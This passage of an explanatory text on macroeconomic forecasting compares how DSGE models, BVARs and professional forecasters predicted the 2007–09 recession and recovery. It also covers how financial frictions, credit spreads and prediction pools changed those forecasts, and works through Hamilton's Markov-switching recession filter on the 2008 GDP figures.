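| AR(1) for growth | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −4.6% |

Inertia delays the rebound by a quarter and deepens the low point, but growth still rises above trend. The AR(1) never predicts above-trend growth here because it has no level of output to return to, so the loss is permanent in its forecasts.

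Whether a DSGE model predicts a rebound depends on which shock the Kalman filter attributes the slump to. In the three-equation model, a fall in government spending lowers output only temporarily, but a negative technology shock lowers the trend itself, so the model predicts a much smaller rebound.

Two models in *Forecasting and Policy Making* (Wieland and Wolters, 2012) gave different growth forecasts. A small projection model from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) allows lasting changes in potential output, the level the economy can sustain. It estimated potential growth at only about 0.5% by the end of 2010 and predicted that GDP growth would slow towards 1.5% in 2012. A larger Smets–Wouters-type model predicted that growth would stay above average for a time from 2011, mainly because of the continuing effect of investment shocks, and then return to its steady rate.

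### Six models and five recessions

To see how such models would have performed, Wieland and Wolters used six models to forecast the US economy around the five recessions between 1980 and 2009. Three small New Keynesian models and a BVAR, which contains no economic theory, used only GDP growth, inflation and the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's policy rate. The other two were larger DSGE models. One was a version of Smets–Wouters with seven data series, and the other was the Federal Reserve's model with eleven, including housing investment and spending on durable goods.

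For every quarter, Wieland and Wolters re-estimated each model on the data available at the time and forecast GDP for that quarter and the next four. They compared each forecast with the GDP figures available two quarters after the quarter being forecast. The tests usually ran from four quarters before a recession's trough to four quarters after it, so they included the early recovery. For the 2008 recession, they ran from 2007Q4 to 2009Q3.

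The benchmarks were two sets of forecasts by people. The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, collects forecasts from 30 to 50 experts each quarter. The Greenbook was the forecast that Federal Reserve staff prepared for each policy meeting, and the Fed kept it confidential for five years. The table gives RMSFEs for annualized growth. For the models, it gives the RMSFE of the average of their six forecasts.

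| Test period | Models, 1 quarter ahead | Greenbook | SPF | Models, 4 quarters ahead | Greenbook | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980Q1–1981Q3 | 5.59 | 6.65 | – | 4.84 | 5.32 | – |
| 1981Q4–1983Q4 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 3.88 | 4.33 | 3.84 | 4.02 |
| 1990Q1–1992Q1 | 2.98 | 2.09 | 1.45 | 2.80 | 2.18 | 2.37 |
| 2000Q4–2002Q4 | 2.25 | 2.20 | 2.30 | 2.19 | 2.18 | 2.13 |
| 2007Q4–2009Q3 | 4.69 | – | 3.30 | 5.62 | – | 5.39 |

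The experts usually did better, but often only slightly, which is surprising given how little data the models used. The models were clearly worse in 1990–92, when their error one quarter ahead was twice the SPF's. In 2000–02 there was almost no difference.

No model was best in every recession. The BVAR was among the most accurate in 1990–92 but among the worst in the early 1980s, when its error for forecasts two quarters ahead reached 8.69 points. Wieland and Wolters suggest that its four lags made each sharp movement in GDP affect its forecasts for several quarters, which reduces accuracy more when growth is volatile.

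### What the models predicted in 2008 and 2009

In the SPF published in August 2008, shortly before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, experts predicted annualized growth of 1.2% in the third quarter and 0.7% in the fourth, according to The Business Times' *Economy Seen Slowing More Sharply* (2008). The first published figures were −0.3% and −3.8%. The experts did see a serious risk of a decline. *Philadelphia Fed Forecast* (2008), an August blog post, reports that they put the chance of negative growth in the fourth quarter at 47%, up from 30% in the previous survey. But their central forecast was a slowdown followed by faster growth in early 2009, and none of them gave a central forecast of a deep recession.

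With the data available in 2008Q3, none of the six models predicted a decline. In a VoxEU column, Wieland and Wolters note that the models predicted even higher growth than most of the experts did, although in this version of the forecasts the models started from the experts' estimate of current-quarter growth.

In 2008Q4, the experts cut their estimates of current growth drastically. The models' own estimates did not fall as much because their data ended in September. Even when the models started from the SPF's estimate, they predicted positive growth for the following quarter. Some experts were gloomier, but the typical forecaster still assumed that the worst quarter had passed. In December, the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Predict Economic Contraction Through Middle of 2009* (2008) reported another survey, in which forecasters expected output to fall at an annual rate of 2.2% in the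 second half of 2008 and 0.9% in the first half of 2009. The forecast for the second half of 2008 was close to the average of the first published figures for the two quarters, but not to the revised ones.

The models did much better on the recovery. From 2009Q2 onwards, several of them predicted growth well, and their forecasts were close to the SPF average. In 2009Q1, forecasts from three of the models were already accurate for the next two quarters when they started from the SPF's estimate of current growth.

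This success is less impressive than it sounds, because the models had been predicting a return to growth all along, and growth eventually returned. Their forecasts were also roughly right about its speed, which is some evidence in their favor. The 2001 recession provides better evidence that a tendency to predict recovery can be useful. In the last quarter of that year, both the SPF and the Greenbook predicted that the recession would deepen, while the Smets–Wouters model correctly predicted a recovery.

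### Which assumptions caused the miss

The models' most obvious disadvantage was late data. A model that uses only quarterly figures has no data on the current quarter, while an expert can follow the news and monthly figures for employment, sales and industrial production. Wieland and Wolters measured how much this mattered by rerunning the models' forecasts with the SPF's estimate of current-quarter growth. The table shows RMSFEs for 2007Q4–2009Q3. The middle row leaves out the Federal Reserve's model, for which the rerun has no result.

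| | Current quarter | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, own estimate of current quarter | 3.91 | 4.69 | 4.94 | 5.29 | 5.62 |
| Models, SPF estimate of current quarter | 1.94 | 4.21 | 4.89 | 5.32 | 5.70 |
| SPF | 1.94 | 3.30 | 4.11 | 4.80 | 5.39 |

The experts had more recent data than the models, which explains all of the difference between their forecasts for the current quarter and about a third of it one quarter ahead. Further ahead, the newer data made almost no difference. Up-to-date data would therefore have helped the models detect the recession once it had started, but would not have stopped them from predicting a quick recovery.

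That prediction follows from the models' assumptions about shocks. The persistent shocks are stationary, so they always fade back to zero, and the new disturbances are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The choice of a normal distribution has little direct effect on the central forecast, because future disturbances would average zero under any distribution with that mean. It has more effect on estimates of risk, because it makes a collapse as large as the one in late 2008 look almost impossible.

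The assumption that shocks are independent is a bigger problem. Whenever growth came in below the forecast, the filter recorded a new bad shock, and the next forecast included no further ones. When Wieland and Wolters broke down the recession with their Smets–Wouters-type model, they found a series of unexpectedly high risk premiums (the extra return that investors demand) and unexpected shortfalls in investment. A long run of bad shocks is unlikely if they are independent, which suggests that something outside the model, such as a spreading credit crisis, was linking them.

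Standard DSGE models had no banking or credit sector in which such a crisis could develop. A rise in borrowing costs could enter only as an outside shock, so they could explain the recession afterwards but could not predict that one loss would lead to another. Including a measure of credit was not always enough. The IMF model included a survey of how strictly banks were lending, and changes in lending standards affected demand for several quarters, but it still missed the recession, a result Wieland and Wolters call somewhat disappointing. Models with financial frictions, in which borrowing costs rise as borrowers' balance sheets weaken, offer a more direct test of whether modelling credit improves forecasts.

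Another possible cause is that economists estimated the models largely on data from the Great Moderation, the period of unusually steady growth from the mid-1980s until 2007. A model fitted to such data will produce small shocks and mild recessions. But Wieland and Wolters estimated the IMF model on data from 1994 to 2007 and the larger model on data from 1965 to 2007, which include the deep recessions of the 1970s and 1980s, and the two models gave roughly similar growth forecasts. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the models also differ in other ways. Still, a longer sample was clearly not enough to prevent the forecasting error.

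The models also set no lower limit on the central bank's interest rate, which in practice could not go much below zero. Both models in the 2012 study predicted negative rates in 2009, which made monetary policy look more stimulating than it could be and helped make the recovery forecasts too optimistic. This error came too late to explain why the forecasts made in 2008Q3 showed no recession.

### The dispute over DSGE models

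Several prominent economists, including Paul Krugman, blamed the failure to foresee the recession on the direction macroeconomics had taken over the previous thirty years, and on DSGE models in particular. Krugman proposed returning to more traditional Keynesian models for policy analysis. In their VoxEU column, Wieland and Wolters reply that DSGE models should not be singled out, because professional forecasters also missed the recession. Those forecasters could use hundreds of data series, information about financial markets and any kind of model, and many probably still preferred the traditional ones.

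The test results support part of this reply. Four quarters ahead, the average model error in 2007–09 was only 4% larger than the SPF's. The BVAR, which contains no theory, did about as badly as the DSGE models, so the theory wasn't what made these forecasts fail. But judgement helped at short horizons, where the experts' errors were much smaller. The comparison also doesn't test Krugman's alternative directly, because none of the six models was the kind of traditional Keynesian model he had in mind. Even the oldest of the five structural models, from 1997, assumed rational expectations.

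A critic could also accept that everyone missed the recession and still object that a model without banks was a poor guide to a banking crisis. In late 2010, Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the European Central Bank, argued that policymakers should keep their DSGE models but develop other tools too, because relying on a single method was dangerous.

Edge and Gürkaynak defend DSGE models differently, by arguing that forecasting is a poor test of them. They re-estimated the Smets–Wouters model at each Greenbook date from 1992 to 2004 and found that its growth forecasts were often more accurate than those of the Greenbook and a BVAR, but that all three sets of forecasts were very poor. The DSGE forecasts explained less than 10% of the variation in GDP growth, and a forecaster who had known average growth for the period and predicted it every quarter would have done about as well.

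Edge and Gürkaynak explain that good monetary policy can make the economy hard to predict. If the central bank sees inflation coming and raises interest rates enough to prevent it, the only remaining changes in inflation are those nobody foresaw. Correct and incorrect models would then both forecast badly, so bad forecasts in a calm period reveal little about whether a model is useful for analyzing policy. They acknowledge that the argument is stronger for inflation than for GDP growth.

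The argument is also much weaker for 2008, when there was a great deal to predict. Edge and Gürkaynak compared the model's errors for 2007Q4, 2008Q3 and 2009Q1 with those of Blue Chip, a monthly poll of about 50 banks, companies and consulting firms. The errors were nearly the same four quarters ahead, but the Blue Chip forecasts improved much more than the model's as the quarter approached. Edge and Gürkaynak attributed the model's poor forecasts to its lack of a financial sector and of a lower limit on interest rates. They expected the next generation of models to include both, and proposed judging those models by whether they could explain the next business cycle, even if they had not forecast it.

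Wickens reaches a similar conclusion from the structure of the models. Their forecasts depend on predictions of variables that the theory does not explain, so a bad forecast may come from errors in those predictions rather than from the theory. He would therefore test the models on how well they fit past data. This is a reasonable defence of a DSGE model as a theory, but it is little help to forecasters, who have to predict the unexplained variables too.

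In normal times, the choice of model depends on how far ahead the forecaster is looking. *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?* (Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi, 2013) compared the Smets–Wouters DSGE model with several statistical models on real-time data for 1992–2007. For GDP growth, a simple autoregression was more accurate one quarter ahead and the DSGE model was more accurate at longer horizons, up to two years, though the average differences were not statistically significant. For inflation, roughly the reverse was true. The rankings also changed over time, and no method was best throughout.

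The same study makes some of the earlier praise for DSGE models look too generous, because researchers had usually compared them with a large BVAR that small VARs and autoregressions could often beat. Gürkaynak and colleagues add that Smets and Wouters designed their model to fit data up to about 2004, so even with old data vintages, only forecasts for later years are a real test of it. They deliberately end their own comparison before the financial crisis, arguing that nobody could expect a model without housing or finance to predict it.

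## What credit spreads and current-quarter data add to DSGE models

The standard DSGE models that missed the recession of 2007–09 had no credit sector, and their data ended a quarter or more before the forecast. Researchers working with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later tested the effect of filling each gap. They added a 1990s theory of borrowing and a credit spread, then updated the spread to the current quarter. With these changes, the model's estimate of growth in the last quarter of 2008 matched that of professional forecasters, but it used data that were complete only in January 2009.

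### The financial accelerator

In 1999, Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist set out the financial accelerator, a theory of how credit makes recessions worse. In their model, entrepreneurs buy capital, such as machines and buildings, partly with their own money and partly with bank loans. When bad luck leaves an entrepreneur unable to repay, the bank seizes what they own, but has to spend money to find out how much that is. To cover this cost, banks charge a premium over the riskless interest rate. Entrepreneurs who put in less of their own money pay a higher premium, because a smaller loss is enough to make them default.

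Suppose a firm owns capital worth 100 and owes 50, so its net worth is 50. If the price of capital falls by 10%, the capital is worth 90 but the debt is still 50. Net worth falls by 20%, to 40, and leverage (capital divided by net worth) rises from 2 to 2.25. Lenders now charge a higher premium, so firms invest less. Weaker demand for capital lowers its price again, which reduces net worth further. Firms need many quarters of profits to rebuild their net worth, so investment can stay low long after the first shock.

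Del Negro and Schorfheide (2012), in *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting*, added this mechanism to the Smets–Wouters model. In slightly simplified notation, the main new equation is

spreadₜ = ζ(qₜ + kₜ − nₜ) + bₜ + σₜ

The spread is the return investors expect from capital over the next quarter, minus the riskless rate. Here q is the price of capital, k is its quantity and n is net worth, all in percentage deviations from the steady state, so the term in brackets is leverage. The risk premium shock b was already in the Smets–Wouters model, while σ is a new shock that makes entrepreneurs' projects riskier. If ζ is 0.05, the rise in leverage of about 12% in the example raises the spread by 0.6 percentage points a quarter, or 2.4 points at an annual rate. If ζ and σ are both zero, the model has no financial accelerator.

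Without data on spreads, the Kalman filter has to infer the risk premium from series such as output, investment and the policy rate. Del Negro and Schorfheide therefore added an observed spread, the yield on Baa corporate bonds (which carry a moderate risk of default) minus the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds. An equation sets this spread equal to the model's spread plus a constant. When the observed spread is higher than the model predicted, the filter raises its estimate of risk or lowers its estimate of net worth, and the forecasts of investment and output fall.

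The two spreads match only loosely, because one is an expected return over a quarter and the other is a gap between long-term bond yields. The bond spread has the practical advantage of being available early. Bond yields are available daily and aren't revised, so a forecaster knows a quarter's average spread as soon as the quarter ends, about a month before the first GDP estimate.

The extended model is still linear, so its forecasts return to the steady state, though more slowly after a financial shock.

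### Three forecasts of the crisis

Del Negro and Schorfheide tested three versions of the model on the data available at three dates. The basic version was the Smets–Wouters model with survey data on long-run inflation expectations. The frictions version added the financial accelerator and the Baa spread. Both used data only up to the last quarter with published GDP figures. The current-data version was the frictions version plus the average spread and the average federal funds rate for the quarter that had just ended.

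The benchmark was the Blue Chip survey published on the same dates. Growth in the table is quarterly, not annualized, so 0.5% is about 2% a year.

| Forecast date | Last GDP data | Blue Chip | Basic version | Frictions version | Current-data version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2007 | 2007Q2 | 0.5% or more each quarter | Barely above zero in 2008Q1 | Slightly lower than basic | Slightly lower than basic |
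| 10 July 2008 | 2008Q1 | Weak growth in 2008, rebound in 2009 | Close to Blue Chip | About zero in 2008Q4, no strong rebound | About zero in 2008Q4, no strong rebound |
| 10 January 2009 | 2008Q3 | About −1.3% for 2008Q4 | +0.5% for 2008Q4 | Zero for 2008Q4 | About −1.3% for 2008Q4 |

The figures published by May 2011 put growth in 2008Q4 at −1.7%, or about −6.6% at an annual rate.

In October 2007, all three versions predicted a weaker economy than the Blue Chip forecasters did, and they correctly predicted the slowdown that winter. The basic version had no credit sector or spread, so these can't explain most of the weakness in the early forecasts. The collapse a year later fell outside the 90% range of every version's forecasts.

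It is unclear how strong a warning the financial data added in 2007. According to Del Negro and Schorfheide, the versions with frictions put the probability of negative growth at 50% or more, quarter by quarter. In a blog post on the same results, Del Negro, Herbst and Schorfheide say only that it was above 25% in the current-data version. A 25% chance of a negative quarter would have been a fairly weak warning, because the basic model's forecast ranges for growth were generally too wide in calm years.

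By July 2008, the credit data made more difference to the forecasts. The versions with frictions did not expect the strong rebound in 2009 that Blue Chip and the basic version did. They still predicted about zero growth for the last quarter of 2008, but gave so much weight to worse outcomes that the actual figure was almost inside their 90% range. The credit data therefore improved the growth forecast during a recession that had already begun, but were less useful for detecting the recession because the central forecast still showed no clear contraction.

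The three versions differed most in January 2009. The basic version's estimate for the fourth quarter of 2008 was more than two points too high. The frictions version did only slightly better, because Lehman Brothers failed in mid-September, too late to change the third quarter's average spread much. Adding the fourth quarter's average spread and interest rate lowered the estimate to −1.3%, the same as Blue Chip's.

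Moving from the basic version to the frictions version lowered the estimate by 0.5 points, and adding the latest financial data lowered it by another 1.3. By this count, nearly three-quarters of the improvement came from the latest data. But the two contributions cannot be fully separated, because the basic version has no equation that uses the spread. Del Negro and Schorfheide also did not include a model, such as a VAR, that uses the latest spread without a theory of credit. That comparison would have shown whether the accelerator was necessary.

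Matching Blue Chip with two extra numbers was still a good result, because the Blue Chip forecasters had monthly data for the quarter, news from financial markets and public statements by officials, none of which the model used directly. The first official estimate was a fall of about 1.0% in the quarter. Both forecasts overstated that fall by 0.3 points, but understated the fall in the May 2011 figure by 0.4 points.

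This forecast is dated ten days after the quarter ended and 40 days after the NBER's committee announced the recession, so the current-data version did not detect the recession before the committee did. A forecaster could have used the daily spreads sooner, for example by averaging them over October and November, but none of the three test dates falls in the autumn of 2008.

### The claim that a pre-crisis model predicted the contraction

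A later paper, *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models* (Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide, 2014), makes a stronger claim for the same kind of model. It states that a model available before the crisis "successfully predicts" a sharp contraction in activity, a prediction made after financial stress rose in 2008Q4.

They estimated the model on data from 1964Q1 to 2008Q3, so the crisis had almost no influence on its parameters. They then added the average spread and federal funds rate for 2008Q4 and made a forecast as of 31 December 2008. The model forecast a fall in output of roughly the right size, followed by a very slow recovery. Its forecast for the level of output in 2012Q3, almost four years ahead, was very close to the actual figure.

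The study was mainly about inflation. The economist Robert Hall and others had argued that New Keynesian models must predict deflation when the economy stays weak for a long time. The study's model instead predicted that inflation would stay around 1%, and by 2012Q3 its forecast of the price level was only about 2% too low. It did much worse on firms' marginal costs, which fell far more than it predicted.

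The forecast used GDP and other data as revised by 2012, which nobody had in 2008. Del Negro and colleagues report that this made little difference, because the earlier forecasts from real-time data were very similar.

The result is good evidence about what happens after spreads rise. Given the stress of late 2008, a theory published years earlier implied a deep slump and a lasting loss of output, whereas the standard DSGE models of the time tended to predict a quick rebound. Avoiding that error for four years is more impressive than estimating growth in a quarter that had already ended.

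But the result doesn't show that the model could predict the crisis, because the jump in the spread was part of its data, not something it predicted. Six months earlier, before that jump, a closely related model had predicted zero growth for 2008Q4. The model's path for 2009 to 2012 can fairly be called a prediction, but its figure for the 2008Q4 contraction is better described as an estimate.

Economists had published the parts of the model before 2008, but the New York Fed's history suggests that a forecaster would not have put them together then. According to *DSGE Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (Cai, Del Negro and colleagues, 2018), the bank's staff adopted a new medium-sized DSGE model in 2008 that used five data series, none of them a credit spread. They added financial frictions in 2010 because the crisis had made the addition seem overdue. Before the crisis, many macroeconomists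 thought that spreads and other financial variables helped little in forecasting. By 2012, anyone testing models knew that this was the recession in which credit mattered most.

### Real forecasts of a slow recovery

The New York Fed's forecasts after 2010 avoid this problem of hindsight because the staff made them at the time. Cai and colleagues compared those made between March 2011 and March 2016 with forecasts from the Blue Chip survey, the SPF and the Summary of Economic Projections. The last of these contains Federal Reserve policymakers' forecasts for up to three years beyond the current year.

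For GDP growth, the model was about as accurate as Blue Chip and the SPF at the horizons those surveys cover. Compared with the policymakers' median forecast, it was slightly less accurate in the first year but clearly more accurate at longer horizons. In early 2011, the policymakers expected growth above 4%, as might follow an ordinary deep recession. The model predicted a slow recovery, and its forecast was much closer to actual growth through 2013. The sample is small, with 19 forecasts in the Blue Chip comparison and only six at the policymakers' longest horizon, all for a single recovery.

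To find out why the model did well, Cai and colleagues reran the forecasts for April 2011 to April 2016 with and without financial frictions. Both versions used the Blue Chip estimates of current-quarter growth and inflation, and the same survey forecasts of interest rates. Because both had equally recent data on growth, this comparison is a better test of the credit mechanism than the January 2009 one. The version with frictions was about as accurate as Blue Chip, while the one without was considerably worse.

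Some of the difference could have come from data on long-run inflation expectations, which only the version with frictions used. But when Cai and colleagues added those data to the version without frictions, its growth forecasts remained just as poor. The interest-rate forecasts explain a little of the gap. When the Federal Reserve said it would keep rates low, the version without frictions predicted an implausibly strong boost to growth. Its forecasts improved when Cai and colleagues removed the interest-rate forecasts, but they were still less accurate than those of the version with frictions.

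The two versions gave different forecasts of the recovery because they attributed the recession to different shocks. The version with frictions attributed it almost entirely to financial shocks. In that version, a rise in the risk premium lowers growth for almost three years before output starts to return to its old path. The version without frictions attributed more of the recession to monetary policy and investment shocks, whose effects fade sooner. When the rebound it forecast did not happen, it attributed the shortfall to new temporary shocks, each of which implied another rebound. By January 2012, these implied rebounds added up to a forecast of very rapid growth.

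A model that always predicted slow recoveries would also have forecast the years after 2009 well, so Cai and colleagues ran the model with frictions on the data available in April 1982, near the end of a deep recession. It correctly predicted a fast recovery because it attributed the recession mainly to shocks that fade quickly, such as tight monetary policy. Its parameters were estimated on data up to 2016, so the test is weaker evidence than a real forecast, but it shows that the model can distinguish between kinds of recession.

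When Cai and colleagues removed the Blue Chip estimates of the current quarter from the version with frictions, its growth forecasts became much less accurate for that quarter but were about as good as before from the next quarter onwards. Wieland and Wolters had found much the same in models without a credit sector.

Current-quarter data and financial frictions therefore seem to correct different errors. Current-quarter data help forecasters estimate how weak the present quarter is, which matters most for detecting a recession. Financial frictions and the credit spread help them forecast how long the weakness will last. The spread in late 2008 helped with both because it was new information and the model treated a financial shock as long-lasting.

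It is harder to say how much of the second gain requires economic theory, because the test added the spread and the accelerator together and cannot separate their effects. Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide note that their forecast agrees with work by Gilchrist and Egon Zakrajšek, who used a different spread in a statistical model without this theory. A simpler model might therefore have been enough for a forecaster who only wanted the growth figures. The theory does explain why the recovery should be slow, and a central bank needs that explanation when it chooses a policy.

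### The cost in ordinary years

Del Negro and Schorfheide found that, between 1992 and 2011, the model without financial frictions forecast growth four quarters ahead more accurately on average than the version with them. The ranking reversed during the crisis. Spreads often move for reasons that have little effect on output, and a linear model responds to those movements as strongly as to the ones that matter.

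In *Forecasting with DSGE models with financial frictions*, Kolasa and Rubaszek (2014) used a similar benchmark model and two extensions to examine the trade-off. One extension added the financial accelerator for firms and used data on business loans and their interest spread. The other added housing, with households that can borrow only up to a share of the value of their homes, and used data on house prices, mortgage loans, mortgage spreads and residential investment.

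They re-estimated the models every quarter and forecast the US economy from 1990 to 2010. They used one dataset ending in 2010Q4, so this was a pseudo-out-of-sample test. The table shows the percentage by which the average forecast for the level of output was too high. Negative numbers mean it was too low.

| Average error in output forecast, % | 1990Q1–2007Q3, 4 quarters ahead | 1990Q1–2007Q3, 8 quarters | 2007Q4–2010Q4, 4 quarters ahead | 2007Q4–2010Q4, 8 quarters |
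|---|---|---|---|---|
| No frictions | +0.6 | +0.3 | +3.4 | +6.8 |
| Frictions for firms | +0.2 | −0.3 | +3.5 | +5.6 |
| Frictions for housing | −1.3 | −2.9 | +0.9 | +4.0 |

All three models predicted too much output during the crisis, but the housing model's average error was much smaller. Its root mean squared forecast errors for output, consumption and investment were 15% to 35% lower than the benchmark's. Kolasa and Rubaszek suggest that it did well because the crisis began in housing and the model used housing data.

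This success looks less specific to housing because the model had already been too pessimistic for years before the crisis. Four quarters ahead, its output forecasts were on average 1.9% lower than the benchmark's before the crisis and 2.5% lower during it. Eight quarters ahead, they were 3.2% lower before the crisis and 2.9% lower during it. Most of its advantage over the benchmark in average error during the crisis could therefore have come from a pessimism that made its forecasts worse in ordinary years. Kolasa and Rubaszek found that its output forecasts before the crisis were significantly less accurate than the benchmark's.

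Kolasa and Rubaszek's model with financial frictions for firms forecast the crisis less well than the New York Fed results might suggest. One quarter ahead, it overpredicted output by 1.0% on average, compared with 0.7% for the benchmark, and investment by 4.2%, compared with 1.9%. Eight quarters ahead, it did better than the benchmark on both. The models differ in several ways, but the pattern fits the other evidence. The model had no financial data for the quarter it was forecasting, so the frictions improved its forecasts of how long the slump would last but not of when it would start.

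In ordinary years, neither extension consistently improved the central forecasts, and both usually made the forecast distributions worse. The benchmark's forecast ranges were already too wide, and the extra frictions widened them further for most variables.

### Shifting weight between models

A forecaster who does not know whether a crisis is coming can use both models and change their weights over time. Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2016), in *Dynamic prediction pools*, did this with the Smets–Wouters models with and without frictions. The combined forecast distribution is

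pₜ = λₜ × p(with frictions) + (1 − λₜ) × p(without frictions)

where the weight λₜ lies between zero and one. For example, suppose the model with frictions gives a 30% chance that output will fall over the next year and the other model gives 10%. With a weight of 0.75 on the model with frictions, the combined probability is 25%. The weight can change each quarter, and a statistical filter estimates it from how much probability each model had given to what later happened.

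*Combining Models for Forecasting and Policy Analysis* (2015), a blog post on the method, reports that the model without frictions was more accurate during long calm stretches between 1991 and 2011. The model with frictions did better after the dot-com boom ended and much better in the recession of 2007–09. Using only information available at the time, the pool shifted weight between the two models quickly enough to be nearly as accurate as the better one in most periods, including that recession.

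Kolasa and Rubaszek found that before the crisis, even an equally weighted average of their three models usually gave better central forecasts than the benchmark, except for consumption. During the crisis, the housing model alone was generally better than the average.

A pool's weights can reflect a forecast's accuracy only after the outcome is known. Del Negro and colleagues scored forecasts of average growth and inflation over four quarters, so it takes about a year to find out how good each forecast was. The period also contains few large shifts in weight, and a reader commenting on the blog post objected that this was too little evidence to predict when the next shift would come.

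Changing the weights also cannot add information that neither model has. In July 2008, the model with frictions predicted about zero growth for the fourth quarter and the basic model predicted weak positive growth, so any weighted average of their central forecasts would have been about zero or higher.

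## How Markov-switching models infer that a recession has begun

Autoregressions and DSGE models forecast a return to a single normal growth rate. A Markov-switching model has two average growth rates, one for expansions and one for recessions, and estimates from the data which of them currently applies. James Hamilton applied this approach to business cycles in 1989. The model's main output is the probability that the economy is in recession, so it is better suited to detecting a recession than to forecasting one. The simplest version uses only GDP, and in 2008 its recession probability became high only after output had collapsed.

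### Two averages and a hidden regime

In Hamilton's 1989 model, average growth switches between regimes, and growth also depends on its own recent values. *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points* (Chauvet and Hamilton, 2006) uses a simpler version without the lagged values, so growth in each quarter is a random draw from one of two normal distributions. With the NBER-based figures from the earlier two-regime example, the means are −1.2% and 4.5%, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points.

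The distributions of GDP growth in recessions and expansions overlap a good deal. In *The Econbrowser Recession Indicator Index*, Hamilton reports that GDP grew in 19 of the 45 recession quarters in the original data and fell in 10 of the expansion quarters, so one quarter's growth figure is rarely enough to tell which regime the economy is in.

The model also uses the persistence of regimes to infer the current one. An expansion has a 0.95 probability of continuing into the next quarter, and a recession has a 0.78 probability. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current regime, so a recession in its sixth quarter is as likely to end as one in its second.

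A forecaster can also estimate all five numbers by maximum likelihood from GDP alone, without using recession dates. This method chooses the values that make the observed growth rates most probable. For 1947 to 2004, it gives mean growth of −0.5% in recessions and 4.6% in expansions, a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and continuation probabilities of 0.74 for recessions and 0.92 for expansions. Hamilton takes the similarity to the NBER-based figures as evidence that recessions are a real feature of the data and not something the dating committee created. Better evidence is that this model's recessions fall at nearly the same dates as the committee's, since a model built with two regimes will find two in almost any series.

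Although growth depends a little on its own past, Guérin and Leiva-Leon (2015), in *Model Averaging in Markov-Switching Models*, also leave out its lagged values, because modelling persistence in the data is likely to make regime changes harder to detect. If lagged growth can explain a run of weak quarters, the model is less likely to attribute them to a recession.

### How the filter works

The calculation that turns growth figures into recession probabilities is called the Hamilton filter. It repeats two steps every quarter. Let Pₜ₋₁ be the probability that the economy was in recession last quarter, given the data up to then. Before the new GDP figure arrives, the probability of recession this quarter is

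ξₜ = 0.78Pₜ₋₁ + 0.05(1 − Pₜ₋₁)

The economy can be in recession now either because an existing recession continued or because an expansion ended.

When the new figure yₜ arrives, the forecaster works out how likely it would be in each regime. Let f_R(yₜ) be the height of the recession distribution at yₜ and f_E(yₜ) the height of the expansion distribution. Bayes' rule then gives the filtered probability:

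Pₜ = ξₜf_R(yₜ) / [ξₜf_R(yₜ) + (1 − ξₜ)f_E(yₜ)]

This becomes the starting point for the next quarter.

The same rule is easier to follow in odds, meaning the probability of recession divided by the probability of expansion. The new odds equal the old odds, ξₜ/(1 − ξₜ), multiplied by the ratio of the two heights. Because both distributions have the same standard deviation, the ratio simplifies to

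f_R(yₜ)/f_E(yₜ) = exp[0.493 × (1.65 − yₜ)]

Growth of 1.65% is halfway between the two means, so it leaves the odds of recession unchanged. Each percentage point below that multiplies the odds by about 1.6, and each point above it divides them by the same factor.

### The filter on the figures of 2008

This example uses growth rates from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2009), the 30 January 2009 release that first reported the fall in GDP in the last quarter of 2008. The calculation starts in 2005Q1 at the long-run recession probability of 18.5%. After two quarters of 4.8% growth in mid-2007, the probability is down to 2.3%.

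For 2007Q4, the prediction step gives 0.78 × 0.023 + 0.05 × 0.977 = 0.067. Published growth was −0.2%. The height of the recession distribution at that point is 0.112 and the height of the expansion distribution is 0.045, so the figure is about 2.5 times as likely in a recession. The updated probability is

(0.067 × 0.112) / (0.067 × 0.112 + 0.933 × 0.045) = 0.15

The later quarters follow in the same way.

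| | 2007Q3 | 2007Q4 | 2008Q1 | 2008Q2 | 2008Q3 | 2008Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth as known in January 2009, % | 4.8 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Recession probability before the figure, % | 10 | 7 | 16 | 21 | 14 | 29 |
| Ratio of the two heights | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 14.7 |
| Filtered recession probability, % | 2 | 15 | 22 | 13 | 33 | 86 |

For the first three quarters of the recession, the filtered probability of recession stayed below 50%. The small decline in GDP at the end of 2007 was weak evidence, and the reported spring growth of 2.8% nearly halved the odds of recession. On 30 October 2008, when the BEA reported third-quarter growth of −0.3%, the filtered probability for that quarter would have been 31%. It would have passed 50% only if GDP had fallen at a rate of about 2% or more.

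The growth forecast was poor as a result. A 31% chance of recession in the third quarter implies a 27% chance in the fourth. Weighting the mean growth rates in recession and expansion by the fourth-quarter probabilities gives a forecast of 2.9%, while the AR(1) with the same long-run properties would have forecast 2.6%. A Markov-switching model's forecast falls sharply only once its estimated probability of recession is high, so until then it can forecast higher growth than a linear model.

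Part of the delay came from the data. The filter gives a 71% probability of recession for the third quarter of 2008 if it starts from the same probability but uses the growth rates published in July 2009 for 2007Q4 to 2008Q3. It still gives only 24% for each of the first two quarters of 2008, so better figures would have brought the signal forward, but not to the start of the recession. Later revisions to fourth-quarter growth mattered much less. The 6.2% fall reported in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter 2008 (preliminary)* (2009) would raise the filtered probability for that quarter from 86% to 95%.

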